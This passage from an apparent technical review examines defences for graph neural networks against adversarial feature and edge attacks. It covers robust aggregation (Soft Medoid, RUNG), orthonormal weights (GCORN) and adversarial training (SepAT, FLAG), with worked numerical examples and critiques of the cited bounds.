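A breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible, guarantees that the damage is finite, but the estimate can still move far enough to change a label. For example, with four clean inputs at zero and one outlier, the Soft Medoid with temperature T moves the most when the outlier is about 0.36T away, and it then moves by 0.028T. At T = 100, an outlier 36 units away moves the estimate by 2.8.

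Geisler and colleagues say that an analytical bound on this movement is out of scope, but an appendix to the 2020 paper derives a loose one, n + 1 times the largest norm among the clean inputs. This bound cannot hold for the Soft Medoid at every distance. In the example above, the clean inputs have norm zero, so the bound would be zero even though the Soft Medoid moves. This does not affect the breakdown theorem, which concerns only outliers that move to infinity.

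Their simulation shows the same dependence on distance. They drew 50 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and replaced a growing share with a cluster of outliers. When the outliers were 1,000 units away, the Soft Medoid at high temperatures had a smaller error than the exact medoid, because it ignored the outliers and averaged the clean points. When there were many outliers 10 units away, its error at high temperatures could instead be larger.

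The theorem also covers only a single aggregation. In a two-layer network, a neighbourhood with a corrupted majority produces a corrupted vector in the first layer, which then counts as a corrupted input in the second. Geisler and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the breakdown point is an established indicator of robustness but "does not prove adversarial robustness", and they recommended testing with attacks and certificates.

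### Why outliers still add up

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) investigated why these defences weaken as attacks grow. They compared the Soft Median with TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, two GNNs from 2021 with quite different layers, and found that all three resisted small structural attacks about equally well but failed under large ones. They attribute this to all three approximately minimising the same kind of penalty.

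Many GNN layers amount to steps towards minimising

Σ over edges ρ(yᵢⱼ) + λ Σ over nodes ‖fᵢ − fᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖², with yᵢⱼ = ‖fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ‖.

Here fᵢ is node i's vector, fᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is its starting vector, and dᵢ is its number of links. The edge term makes the vectors of linked nodes similar, and the node term keeps each vector close to its starting value. The squared penalty ρ(y) = y² gives APPNP, and also the GCN if λ = 0. TWIRLS uses ρ(y) = y by default, apart from a different scaling by degree. ElasticGNN uses either a combination of y and y² or a version that sums absolute differences entry by entry, and it minimises the objective with a different algorithm. The Soft Median approximates the dimension-wise median, which minimises the sum of absolute differences within one neighbourhood. Hou and colleagues group the unsquared penalties as ℓ1 penalties.

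The slope of the penalty determines how hard a neighbour pulls on a node. Under a squared penalty, the pull grows with distance, so one outlier can dominate. Under an ℓ1 penalty, every neighbour pulls with the same strength regardless of distance. This limits the effect of each outlier but never removes it. The pulls of outliers on the same side add up, so the bias grows with their number, well before they reach the breakdown point.

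The Soft Median fits this account less well than the other two, because its weights fall exponentially with distance, so a remote outlier has almost no direct effect. The outlier still shifts the median x̄ on which the weights are centred, so some bias remains.

### RUNG and the minimax concave penalty

To remove the bias, Hou and colleagues chose a penalty that stops growing. The minimax concave penalty, which statisticians developed for a similar bias in regression, is

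ρ(y) = y − y²/(2γ) for y < γ, and ρ(y) = γ/2 for y ≥ γ.

The function is nearly equal to y for small differences. Its slope is 1 − y/γ up to the threshold γ, beyond which the function is constant.

The edge weights follow from a standard technique, iteratively reweighted least squares. At each step, the algorithm replaces ρ(y) with a simpler function wy² + constant that touches ρ at the current difference, has the same slope there and lies above ρ everywhere else. The slopes match when 2wy = ρ′(y), so

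w = ρ′(y)/(2y) = ½(1/y − 1/γ) for y < γ, and w = 0 for y ≥ γ.

Hou and colleagues drop the factor of ½ and write the weight as max(0, 1/y − 1/γ). An edge whose ends differ by γ or more therefore has zero weight, which effectively removes it from the graph. As γ grows without limit, the weight approaches 1/y, the ℓ1 case.

With γ = 3, a neighbour's pull under the three penalties is as follows, leaving out constant factors:

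| Difference y | Squared | ℓ1 | Minimax concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Their network, RUNG, first passes each node's features through an ordinary neural network to obtain fᵢ⁽⁰⁾. It then applies ten aggregation layers, each of which recomputes the edge weights and updates every node:

fᵢ ← (Σⱼ wᵢⱼfⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ) + λfᵢ⁽⁰⁾) / (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ/dᵢ + λ).

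The sums run over i's neighbours. Hou and colleagues prove that no such update increases the total penalty, so the layers need no step size. The proof does not guarantee that the updates reach the best solution, because the penalty is not convex and the outcome can depend on the starting point.

### The simulation

To illustrate the bias, Hou and colleagues mixed clean points from a normal distribution centred at (0, 0) with outliers from a narrower one centred at (8, 8). Outliers made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the mixture, from which they estimated the mean of the clean points. The ordinary mean was far from the true mean. The ℓ1 estimate was closer but moved further away as the share of outliers grew, while the estimate from the minimax concave penalty stayed close at all three levels.

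They present these results as plots, but a one-dimensional version is easy to calculate. Let the clean values follow a standard normal distribution and let the outliers lie around 8. The correct answer is 0, and with very many points the estimates are:

| Share of outliers | Mean | Median | Soft Median, T = 1 | Minimax concave, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 2.40 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
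| 45% | 3.60 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The median moves so far at 45% corruption because the middle of the whole dataset is then the 91st percentile of the clean values. The Soft Median has about half the median's bias, but its bias grows in the same way. The last column assumes that the search starts near the clean points.

When outliers made up more than half of the points, the minimax concave estimate converged to the centre of the outliers. The penalty gives distant points no influence, so once the estimate is among the outliers, the clean points no longer affect it.

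### When a minority of the neighbourhood is corrupt

An outlier affects a single aggregation in the same way whether the attacker added an edge to it or created it by rewriting an existing neighbour's features. The theorems therefore apply to feature attacks that corrupt some nodes severely and leave the rest unchanged, such as replacing the features of randomly chosen nodes with random numbers.

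How much the theorems help depends on the number of neighbours. If all inputs have equal weight, these are the chances that the corrupted inputs in a neighbourhood reach the breakdown point of a median:

| Inputs (node and neighbours) | Corrupted inputs needed | 10% of nodes corrupt | 30% of nodes corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19% | 51% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 11 | 6 | 0.03% | 7.8% |

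With five inputs and 10% of nodes corrupt, the mean has a 41% chance of receiving an outlier, while the median has a 0.9% chance of receiving enough outliers to break it. A node with a single neighbour gains nothing from the median, because one corrupted input out of two is enough to break either estimate. Such nodes are common. The average number of neighbours is only 3.5 on CiteSeer, 4.5 on PubMed and 5.7 on Cora-ML, and a few nodes with very many neighbours raise these averages.

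Unequal weights can make aggregation less robust. Suppose a paper has two neighbours, the first with no other links and the second with 100 links, including its self-link. A GCN gives the paper itself a weight of 0.333, the first neighbour 0.408 and the second 0.058. The first neighbour outweighs the other two inputs together, so an attacker who corrupts that one node controls the result.

Geisler and colleagues found in 2020 that the Soft Medoid did best on nodes with many neighbours, so they combined it with graph diffusion (GDC), a preprocessing step that links each node to the nodes that a random walk starting from it often visits. They kept the 64 strongest links per node on Cora-ML and CiteSeer. The combination was up to eight times as robust to edge changes as a GCN on nodes with few links. It should also help against a few corrupted neighbours, although 64 links offer less protection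 than they would if their weights were equal.

A distance-based rule can also only reduce the influence of corrupted features if they lie unusually far from the others. Two Cora papers with 18 words each, three of them shared, differ in 30 entries, a distance of √30 ≈ 5.5. If an attacker adds five words that the other paper lacks, the distance rises to √35 ≈ 5.9. Papers on the same topic vary by more than that, so distance gives little basis for reducing the altered paper's influence. The network's learned weights may enlarge the difference, since an attacker chooses words that they amplify, but the breakdown theorem still describes wholesale replacement of features much better than it describes a few flipped words.

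### When every node is corrupt

If all nodes receive independent noise, there is no clean majority, so the theorems give no guarantee and the mean is usually the better choice. With Gaussian noise, the median's variance is 1.43 times the mean's for five inputs and approaches π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as the number of neighbours grows. The medoid does much worse in high dimensions, where all the noisy vectors lie at similar distances from each other. It returns one of them with nearly all its noise, so with five inputs its variance is almost five times the mean's. The geometric median and the soft estimates stay close to the mean in high dimensions, because similar distances lead to similar weights.

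Coordinated changes are worse still. If an attacker adds the same vector to every input, the distances between inputs do not change, and neither do the weights of the Soft Medoid or the Soft Median. The estimate moves exactly as far as the GCN's average would. A median therefore does not protect against an equal shift of all nodes, which Mafi and colleagues found nearly as damaging as their full closed-form attack.

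RUNG has the same weakness against the full attack, which shifts each node's features by an amount proportional to √dᵢ. Because RUNG compares fᵢ/√dᵢ with fⱼ/√dⱼ, the attack changes every node's term by the same vector and leaves every difference yᵢⱼ unchanged. If the network before the aggregation layers were linear, the perturbation would leave all edge weights unchanged and pass through in full. The ReLUs in a real network make the cancellation inexact, but there is no reason to expect them to provide a defence.

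### When the target itself is corrupt

The methods differ most under a direct feature attack. The Soft Medoid treats the node's own vector as one input among several, so clean neighbours with more total weight can override it. TWIRLS, ElasticGNN and RUNG all include the term λ‖fᵢ − fᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖², which keeps the node's vector close to its starting value. This is useful under a structural attack, which leaves the starting value clean, but under a direct feature attack it keeps the node close to the corrupted input.

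Suppose a corrupted target node starts at 10 and has four clean neighbours fixed at 0, with λ = 0.25 and no scaling by degree. The squared penalty moves the target to 0.59. The ℓ1 penalty moves it to 2, because each neighbour pulls with a fixed strength. The minimax concave penalty with γ = 3 leaves it at 10, because the differences across all four edges exceed the threshold and the edges get zero weight. RUNG would thus protect the neighbours by cutting off the corrupted node, but would then label that node from its corrupted features alone.

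This reverses the usual ranking, with the squared penalty best and RUNG worst. The calculation covers one node, and a perturbation that stays below γ would not isolate the target. AirGNN, a defence designed for corrupted features, instead applies the unsquared distance to the residual term.

### Tests on changed edges

Geisler and colleagues restricted the 2021 paper to structural attacks. The main experiments in the 2020 paper also changed edges, as did nearly all those of Hou and colleagues. These are some of the latter's results on Cora-ML when the attacker changed edges to fool an ordinary GCN and applied the same changes to the other networks:

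| Network | No attack | 10% of edges changed | 40% of edges changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0% | 70.6% | 49.8% |
| Soft Median | 85.0% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| ElasticGNN | 85.9% | 79.0% | 63.6% |
| TWIRLS | 84.2% | 79.7% | 72.8% |
| RUNG with an ℓ1 penalty | 85.8% | 79.7% | 67.1% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 82.9% | 77.9% |
| Features only | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |

The four ℓ1 networks are within 0.7 points of each other at 10%, as expected from their shared penalty, but up to 12.4 points apart at 40%, so the penalty alone does not explain the results. Hou and colleagues note that TWIRLS recomputes its edge weights in only one layer and does not always reach the minimum of its penalty. The two versions of RUNG provide a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the penalty, and the version with the minimax concave penalty scores 10.8 points higher.

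The last row shows why these results may not carry over to feature attacks. A network that uses only features is unaffected by changes to edges, and RUNG gains robustness by discarding suspicious edges and relying more on each node's own features. If those features are corrupt, the discarded edges may be the best remaining information. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) adapts its attacks to the Soft Median, but these attacks also target edges rather than features.

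One experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closer to a feature attack. They added as many as 100 new nodes to CiteSeer, with a degree budget of 200, and left the original features unchanged. Accuracy fell from about 75% to 28.1% for the GCN, 38.9% for the Soft Median and 51.1% for RUNG. The attacker in such a test controls where the new nodes attach as well as their features. If the degree budget applies to each node, the attacker could add 20,000 edges to a graph with fewer than 5,000, enough for corrupted neighbours to outnumber clean ones at many nodes.

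### The test on corrupted features

Geisler and colleagues do test binary features in an appendix to their 2020 paper, using certificates instead of attacks. They classified 10,000 noisy copies of the graph and took a majority vote for each node. The noise deleted each word with a probability of 40% and added each absent word with a probability of 0.1%. From the votes, they calculated how many words could be added and deleted without changing a node's predicted label, a guarantee that holds with high probability. For each combination of additions and deletions, they found the share of nodes that were both correctly labelled and certified. The score is the sum of these shares, excluding clean accuracy, and higher is better.

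| Network | Features, Cora-ML | Features, CiteSeer | Edges, Cora-ML | Accuracy, Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5.73 | 4.43 | 1.84 | 82.3% |
| GCN with diffusion | 5.80 | 5.21 | 1.98 | 82.5% |
| Dimension-wise median | 4.66 | 4.28 | 2.38 | 80.4% |
| Medoid | 1.98 | 1.69 | 4.05 | 74.2% |
| Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 5.07 | 4.93 | 4.31 | 81.9% |
| Soft Medoid, T = 0.5 | 4.15 | 4.55 | 5.07 | 79.6% |
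| Soft Medoid, T = 0.2 | 2.90 | 3.52 | 5.60 | 76.8% |
| Soft Medoid variant, T = 10 | 7.15 | 5.62 | 1.12 | 81.1% |

All the networks below the first row use graph diffusion, so the second row is the fairest baseline. Lowering the temperature makes the Soft Medoid more robust to changed edges and less robust to changed features. At T = 0.2, its score on Cora-ML is three times the GCN's for edges and half the GCN's for features. The pattern is the same on PubMed, where the feature score is 4.40 for the GCN and 2.44 for the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2. The differences at T = 1 are less certain, because the error ranges overlap on CiteSeer and nearly touch on Cora-ML.

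Geisler and colleagues' results contain exceptions to the trade-off between features and edges, which they describe as very consistent across architectures. On CiteSeer, APPNP scored higher than the GCN on both features (5.08 against 4.43) and edges (2.21 against 1.24), and GAT scored lower on both.

The certification method probably explains much of the medoid's poor result. It adds noise to every node by deleting two words in five. Averaging works best under these conditions, and relying on one neighbour, as the medoid does, works worst. The scores are therefore weak evidence about an attack that corrupts a few neighbours and leaves the rest unchanged, where the breakdown theorem favours the Soft Medoid.

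The variant in the last row of the table, which Geisler and colleagues designed for features, supports this reading. It uses the weights sᵢ without multiplying them by the original weights aᵢ, and the high temperature probably makes the sᵢ fairly even. The result resembles a plain average over as many as 64 nodes, in which the target's own features count for little. This version of the Soft Medoid, probably the closest to an unweighted mean, had the best result for features in the experiment, 25% above the GCN on Cora-ML and 27% above it on CiteSeer, but the lowest score for edges among the networks in the table.

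## Limiting sensitivity: orthonormal weights and training against the worst direction

Robust aggregation offers no protection when an attacker shifts every node in the same way. Another kind of defence leaves aggregation unchanged and limits how much a change in the features can change the network's output. To do this, Abbahaddou and colleagues constrain the weight matrices, and Mafi and colleagues train the network against their closed-form attack.

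### Expected robustness and its bound

Abbahaddou and colleagues define the vulnerability of a network f as

Adv[f] = P( ‖f(X̃) − f(X)‖ > σ ).

X̃ is a perturbed version of the features X in which no node's features change by more than ε, and σ is the largest change in output the user will tolerate. If the vulnerability is at most γ, the network has expected robustness at level γ. "Expected" refers to how often perturbations succeed rather than whether a successful one exists.

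For a GCN with L layers, their theorem gives

γ = ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · … · ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ · ε · ŵ / σ,

where the first factors are the norms of the layers' weight matrices and ŵ depends only on the graph. The proof has four steps:

1. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers, and multiplying a vector by W enlarges it by at most ‖W‖. After one layer, the change at node u is therefore at most ‖W‖ times a weighted sum of the changes at u and its neighbours, with the entries of Â as weights.
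2. Over L layers, the norms multiply and Â becomes Âᴸ.
3. No node's features change by more than ε, so the change at u is at most ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · … · ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ · ε · ŵᵤ, where ŵᵤ is the sum of row u of Âᴸ. This is the total weight of all walks of L steps that start at u. Let ŵ be the largest ŵᵤ in the graph.
4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds σ is at most its average divided by σ. The average change cannot exceed the largest one, which gives γ.

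The theorem describes the walks as having L − 1 steps, but the sum in its proof uses L steps. The theorem also uses matrix norms based on sums of absolute weights. The same argument works with the spectral norm, the norm that orthonormal weights control.

This bound holds for networks with ReLUs because it multiplies the norms of the separate layers. The formula of Mafi and colleagues instead uses the norm of the multiplied matrices, which can be too small. In the earlier counterexample, where the output was |x|, the matrices multiply to 0, so the norm of their product is also 0. Each matrix has norm √2, so multiplying the separate norms gives a bound of 2, which is above the true change of 1.

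This example uses the star with seven leaves, two layers with norms 2 and 1.5, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. If every node starts with the value 1, the first aggregation gives 1/8 + 7/4 = 1.875 at the centre and 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 at each leaf. The second gives 1.547 at the centre and 0.844 at each leaf, so ŵ = 1.547 and γ = 2 × 1.5 × 0.1 × 1.547 / 0.5 = 0.93.

### Dense and sparse graphs

Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude from the theorem that feature attacks are more effective on dense graphs, where a perturbation can travel along more walks. Four graphs with eight nodes and two layers give a different picture:

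| Graph | Edges | Largest walk sum ŵ | Total over all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7 | 1.06 | 7.96 |
| Star | 7 | 1.55 | 7.45 |
| Ring | 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| Every pair linked | 28 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

The number of edges alone does not determine a graph's walk sums. The fully linked graph has three and a half times as many edges as the ring, yet their walk sums are the same. The chain and the star have different walk sums despite having equally many edges. A dense graph has more walks, but Â gives each of them less weight, and the two effects cancel whenever all nodes have the same number of links.

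Differences in degree between nodes raise ŵ. Since aggregation leaves the values √dᵤ unchanged, ŵᵤ cannot exceed √(dᵤ/d_min), where d_min is the smallest degree in the graph. In a star, the centre's walk sum after one layer grows roughly with the square root of the number of leaves. The prediction about density suits networks that add up their neighbours' features without dividing by degree, such as the graph isomorphism network (GIN). Abbahaddou and colleagues' bound for GIN grows with the largest degree, but it is very loose, because it stays above zero even when ε = 0.

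The bound is highest for well-connected nodes, but *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* found that feature attacks mostly fail against them. The two results concern different attackers. The walk sum assumes that the features of all nodes change by ε together, so a node with many neighbours receives many coordinated changes. If the attacker controls only one node v, only the entry of Âᴸ for u and v matters, and it usually shrinks as the number of links grows.

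### A low failure rate and the worst case

Abbahaddou and colleagues also state a lemma that a network with expected robustness at level γ has worst-case robustness at the same level. They argue that the worst perturbations within the budget are a subset of all perturbations within it, so the probability of failing on the former cannot exceed the probability of failing on the latter. Abbahaddou repeated the lemma in the 2025 thesis.

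If P is the chance that a randomly drawn perturbation succeeds, the lemma does not protect against an attacker, who chooses the perturbation. Suppose a network has a single node with 1,433 features, its output moves by the distance those features travel along one particular direction, and the tolerance is half the budget ε. An attacker who moves the features by ε along that direction always succeeds. A random point in the ball of radius ε typically moves them about 0.026ε along it, and fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ random points would exceed the tolerance, so the expected vulnerability is practically zero.

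The formula could also mean the chance that the ball contains at least one successful perturbation. The lemma is true but trivial in that case, because expected and worst-case robustness are then the same. But Abbahaddou and colleagues use the other meaning when they estimate vulnerability from samples, and the lemma is false under that meaning.

Their bound still holds despite this problem, because step 3 of the proof limits the change for every perturbation in the ball, including the worst, before step 4 introduces any probability. If γ is below 1, the largest possible change is below σ, so no perturbation succeeds. The risk for the star, whose γ is 0.93, is therefore zero rather than 93%. Doubling the budget would raise γ to 1.86, which gives no information because every probability is at most 1. As a bound on a probability, γ is never tight between 0 and 1, because the true probability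 is then zero, although Abbahaddou and colleagues describe the bound as tight based on an experiment on Cora.

The useful result is therefore the inequality in step 3. A change of norm c in a node's scores can alter the gap between two classes by at most √2·c, so a node keeps its label if its top class leads every other class by more than √2 times the bound. Abbahaddou and colleagues do not use the inequality this way. Their experiments also place an ordinary neural network after the two GCN layers to produce the final scores, and a guarantee would have to include the norms of that network's weights.

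### Estimating vulnerability from samples

To estimate vulnerability, Abbahaddou and colleagues draw perturbations from the ball of radius ε and count how often the output moves by more than σ. They first draw a radius r and then a perturbation of that size. In K dimensions the volume of a ball is proportional to rᴷ, so the radius has density

p(r) = K rᴷ⁻¹ / εᴷ for r between 0 and ε.

On Cora, K = 1,433. The share of the ball within 99% of its radius is 0.99¹⁴³³, about one part in 1.8 million, and half of all samples have a radius above 0.9995ε. On ogbn-arxiv, with 128 features, 28% of samples fall below 0.99ε but only 0.14% below 0.95ε. (These figures are for one node. For the largest change among n nodes, the exponent should be nK, which the paper's lemma overlooks, but this only pushes the samples closer to the edge.)

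An average over the whole neighbourhood is therefore effectively an average over points on its surface, in random directions. Abbahaddou and colleagues used an ε of 10, so a sample on Cora resembles independent noise of scale 10/√1,433 ≈ 0.26 on every feature, about half the scale of the milder of their two noise attacks.

They drew 100 samples per graph and found that the estimate hardly varied after about 40. Random directions in so many dimensions have much the same effect, so a stable estimate does not show that the samples cover the ball. An appendix gives a formula for the number of samples needed to be 95% sure of hitting a given smaller ball inside the large one. For one Cora node, the formula gives 5.4 million samples if the smaller ball has 99% of the full radius, and a number with more than 400 digits if it has half the radius.

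GCORN, the defence that Abbahaddou and colleagues derived from their bound, had the lowest estimated vulnerability on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. In whole-graph classification, its estimated vulnerability was nearly the same as that of the two other networks tested. These estimates measure how networks respond to noise, so they cannot show whether a network has a few very sensitive directions of the kind that PGD and SepAttack exploit.

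### How GCORN makes weights orthonormal

A matrix W is orthonormal if its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so that WᵀW = I. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, are all 1, so its spectral norm is also 1. If all the weight matrices of a GCN are orthonormal, the bound on the change at node u is ε · ŵᵤ.

GCORN replaces each weight matrix W with the nearest orthonormal one, which is W(WᵀW)^(−1/2). To avoid computing the inverse square root, it uses an iteration that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. The simplest version is

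Ŵ ← Ŵ(I + ½Q), with Q = I − ŴᵀŴ.

The bracket contains the first two terms of the Taylor series for (I − Q)^(−1/2), and higher-order versions add more terms. Each iteration changes every singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Dividing W by its spectral norm first puts all singular values between 0 and 1, and repeated iterations then move the positive ones towards 1.

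Suppose the learned matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), with singular values 4 and 2. Dividing by 4 gives the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Then

- ŴᵀŴ has the rows (0.625, 0.375) and (0.375, 0.625);
- I + ½Q has the rows (1.1875, −0.1875) and (−0.1875, 1.1875);
- the new Ŵ has the rows (0.844, 0.156) and (0.156, 0.844).

The smaller singular value has risen from 0.5 to 0.688. Three more iterations raise it to 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999, and the matrix approaches the identity.

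Every step is differentiable, so GCORN runs the iteration each time it applies the network during training. The optimiser adjusts W, and the predictions use Ŵ. Abbahaddou and colleagues report that the amount of computation is proportional to e³, where e is the length of the hidden vectors, and doesn't depend on the size of the graph. The number of input features also appears to affect training time, since the first layer's matrix has one row per feature. Training time increased by 1% on ogbn-arxiv (128 features), 24% on PubMed (500), 71% on Cora (1,433), 92% on CiteSeer (3,703) and 154% on CS (6,805). On Cora it rose from 2.8 to 4.8 seconds. A third-order version took 10.9 seconds and had a clean accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 78.8% for the first-order version and 79.2% for an ordinary GCN.

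Parseval regularisation, which Cisse and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2017, pursues the same goal less strictly. It adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, which encourages orthonormal weights but does not enforce them, because training must also reduce the rest of the loss. With a suitable scaling of the penalty, a gradient step of size ½ on it is exactly one first-order Björck iteration. The bound gives no reason to prefer either method, but Abbahaddou and colleagues chose the iteration because they found that Parseval regularisation could reduce accuracy and that its strength was hard to tune on large datasets.

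### Does shrinking the weights help?

Mafi and colleagues object to defences that only make the weights smaller. Halving every weight in a linear GCN's combined matrix W halves how far an attack moves the scores, but it also halves the gaps between the scores of different classes, so the same perturbations change the same labels. This remains true with ReLUs if the layers have no bias terms, because halving a ReLU's input halves its output.

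The objection applies to the theorem of Abbahaddou and colleagues because its tolerance σ is a fixed distance. Dividing the last weight matrix by 10 divides γ by 10 but protects no additional labels, so a small γ is meaningful only relative to the gaps between scores.

Orthonormal weights are a different matter, because they change the proportions between singular values as well as their overall size. Suppose an isolated node has two features, and its scores are 4x₁ for topic A and x₂ for topic B. The singular values are 4 and 1. These are the smallest changes in the features that alter the label of a typical paper on each topic:

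| Weights | Paper on A, features (1, 0) | Paper on B, features (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original (4 and 1) | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Divided by 4 (1 and 0.25) | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Orthonormal (1 and 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Division has no effect, which is consistent with the objection. Orthonormal weights nearly triple the protection of the weaker paper but somewhat reduce that of the stronger one. They do not always help. In the earlier example, where one feature separated the topics and the other raised both scores equally, evening out the singular values does not move the boundary between the topics. If the second feature were mostly noise, giving it equal weight could do harm, although a network trained under the constraint can learn to avoid such features. Cora's first layer keeps only 16 of 1,433 directions, which leaves plenty of room to avoid them.

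The objection undermines the theorem's explanation of GCORN's results, but does not refute GCORN itself. The theorem depends only on the largest singular value of each matrix, so dividing each matrix by its spectral norm would give the same γ as making it orthonormal. Doing so after training would change no labels, so rescaling a trained network could not produce GCORN's increase in accuracy on Cora under the milder noise, from 68.4% to 77.1%. The more likely causes are the more even singular values and the effect of a fixed scale on training, since a network that cannot reduce its loss by enlarging its weights has to find directions that separate the classes better. A network trained with spectral scaling alone would help distinguish these causes, but the published comparison does not include one.

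Equal singular values should also weaken SepAttack, which perturbs features along the direction that the weights amplify most. If all the layers are orthonormal, the combined weight matrix of a linear GCN amplifies every direction it retains by the same factor. But the attacker can choose the direction that best separates two classes. Mafi and colleagues did not test their attack against GCORN.

### SepAT: training against the closed-form attack

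Mafi and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training, in which the network trains on features that an attack has perturbed. The usual aim is to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over ‖ΔX‖_F ≤ δ of loss(f(X + ΔX), y),

where y stands for the correct labels. The inner maximum is as hard to find as the worst attack, and approximating it with k steps of PGD makes training roughly k times as expensive.

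Their method, SepAT, uses the closed-form perturbation ΔX* in place of that search. It minimises

loss(f(X), y) + λ‖W⁽¹⁾‖²_F + (α/n) Σᵤ ( ‖f(X + ΔX*)ᵤ − f(X)ᵤ‖² + ‖f(X − ΔX*)ᵤ − f(X)ᵤ‖² ),

where the sum runs over the n labelled nodes. The first term rewards correct labels on the clean features. The second is weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights. The third penalises any movement of the output when the features shift along the worst direction. It includes both signs because training against one could leave the network exposed to the other.

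The feature direction depends on the weights, so SepAT updates it at every training step. Each update needs only one multiplication by W and its transpose, starting from the previous direction. Mafi and colleagues increased the budget from 0 to 10 over the first 50 passes through the data, because training was erratic when the penalty began at full strength.

SepAT uses its third term instead of a penalty on the spectral norm of W because an optimiser could reduce a spectral penalty by shrinking all the weights. But shrinking the weights also reduces the third term, since all the outputs then move less. In both cases, the first term counteracts the shrinking because it rewards confident predictions. The better argument for SepAT is that it measures how the real network, including its ReLUs, responds to a specific perturbation.

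These are the results for two-layer GCNs with a budget of 10:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, GCN → SepAT | Accuracy under SepAttack, GCN → SepAT | Average gain over five budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% → 82.2% | 16.0% → 41.3% | 23.4 points |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% → 68.2% | 15.4% → 33.2% | 15.1 points |
| PubMed | 78.1% → 75.9% | 40.6% → 42.6% | 1.6 points |

On Cora and CiteSeer, SepAT greatly improves accuracy under attack and loses little clean accuracy. On PubMed, it loses more clean accuracy than it gains on average under attack. On all three datasets, its accuracy under attack is still far below that of label propagation, which ignores features, so discarding the features would work better than SepAT against an attack this strong.

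According to Mafi and colleagues, the PubMed result arises because SepAT stabilises only the feature direction, while most of the damage on PubMed comes from combining that direction with the right distances for each node. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their loss, which uses the complete perturbation, including the distances. The penalty may instead cover too few nodes. With 20 labelled papers per topic, the penalty constrains 60 of PubMed's 19,717 papers, compared with 140 of 2,708 on Cora.

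The main weakness is that SepAT is tested only against the perturbations it trains against, ΔX* and −ΔX*, at budgets up to the training budget. Mafi and colleagues call the lower of the two resulting accuracies "worst-case accuracy", but acknowledge that they did not test attacks along other directions. The evaluation omits PGD, which had done more damage than SepAttack to undefended GCNs on all four citation datasets.

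SepAT could also do well on this test without becoming robust. It calculates ΔX* from the multiplied weight matrices, as if there were no ReLUs. Training can therefore reduce the penalty either by making the network less sensitive or by making the formula less accurate about where the network is sensitive. The network with output |x| is an extreme case, because the formula gives no direction to attack. Running PGD against SepAT would show whether something similar happens in practice.

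### Training with gradient-based perturbations

The obvious alternative is to train on perturbations from PGD or a cheaper approximation. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, introduced the best-known method of this kind for node features, FLAG. For each update of the weights, it does the following:

1. Add a random number between −α and α to every feature, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the features.
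2. Move every feature by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and compute both gradients again.
3. Repeat step 2 once, then update the weights with the average of the three weight gradients.

Ordinary PGD training updates the weights using only the final perturbation, and the earlier passes through the network only help find it. FLAG uses all three passes to update the weights, so the network trains on perturbations of up to α, 2α and 3α per feature. Kong and colleagues chose not to project the perturbations back into a budget, because larger perturbations can help a network generalise and graph features have no accepted threshold below which a change is imperceptible. They also found it useful to perturb unlabelled nodes more than labelled ones.

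FLAG raised the accuracy of GAT on ogbn-products, a large network of products, from 79.5% to 81.8%. PGD training with eight steps reached 81.0%. A shorter run of FLAG took 91 minutes, compared with 88 for ordinary training, and still reached 80.6%. On ogbn-arxiv, FLAG raised the accuracy of a GCN only from 71.7% to 72.0%.

All of these accuracies were measured on unperturbed data. Kong and colleagues wanted to improve predictions on such data, and their results tables include no tests under attack. The survey *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning* (2022) correctly lists FLAG under adversarial training, but the published gains are not evidence of robustness.

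They are interesting because adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers. Kong and colleagues suspect that the discreteness of node features explains the difference. In a small experiment on Cora, training a GCN on one-step gradient perturbations improved clean accuracy with the original binary features, but reduced it after they added enough Gaussian noise to make the features continuous. They had no theory to explain this. SepAT lowered clean accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer despite their binary features, though its perturbations differ from FLAG's in size as well as direction.

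SepAT's speed advantage also holds only against training with many steps of PGD. For each update, it runs the network three times, on the clean features, on X + ΔX* and on X − ΔX*, which is the same number of passes as FLAG.

Nobody has trained the same GCN with SepAT, FLAG and full PGD and then attacked all three versions, so it is unknown which protects best. PGD training probably protects against more attacks, because SepAT prepares a network only for one shift and its reverse.

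## Noise as a defence: noisy training, averaged predictions and certificates

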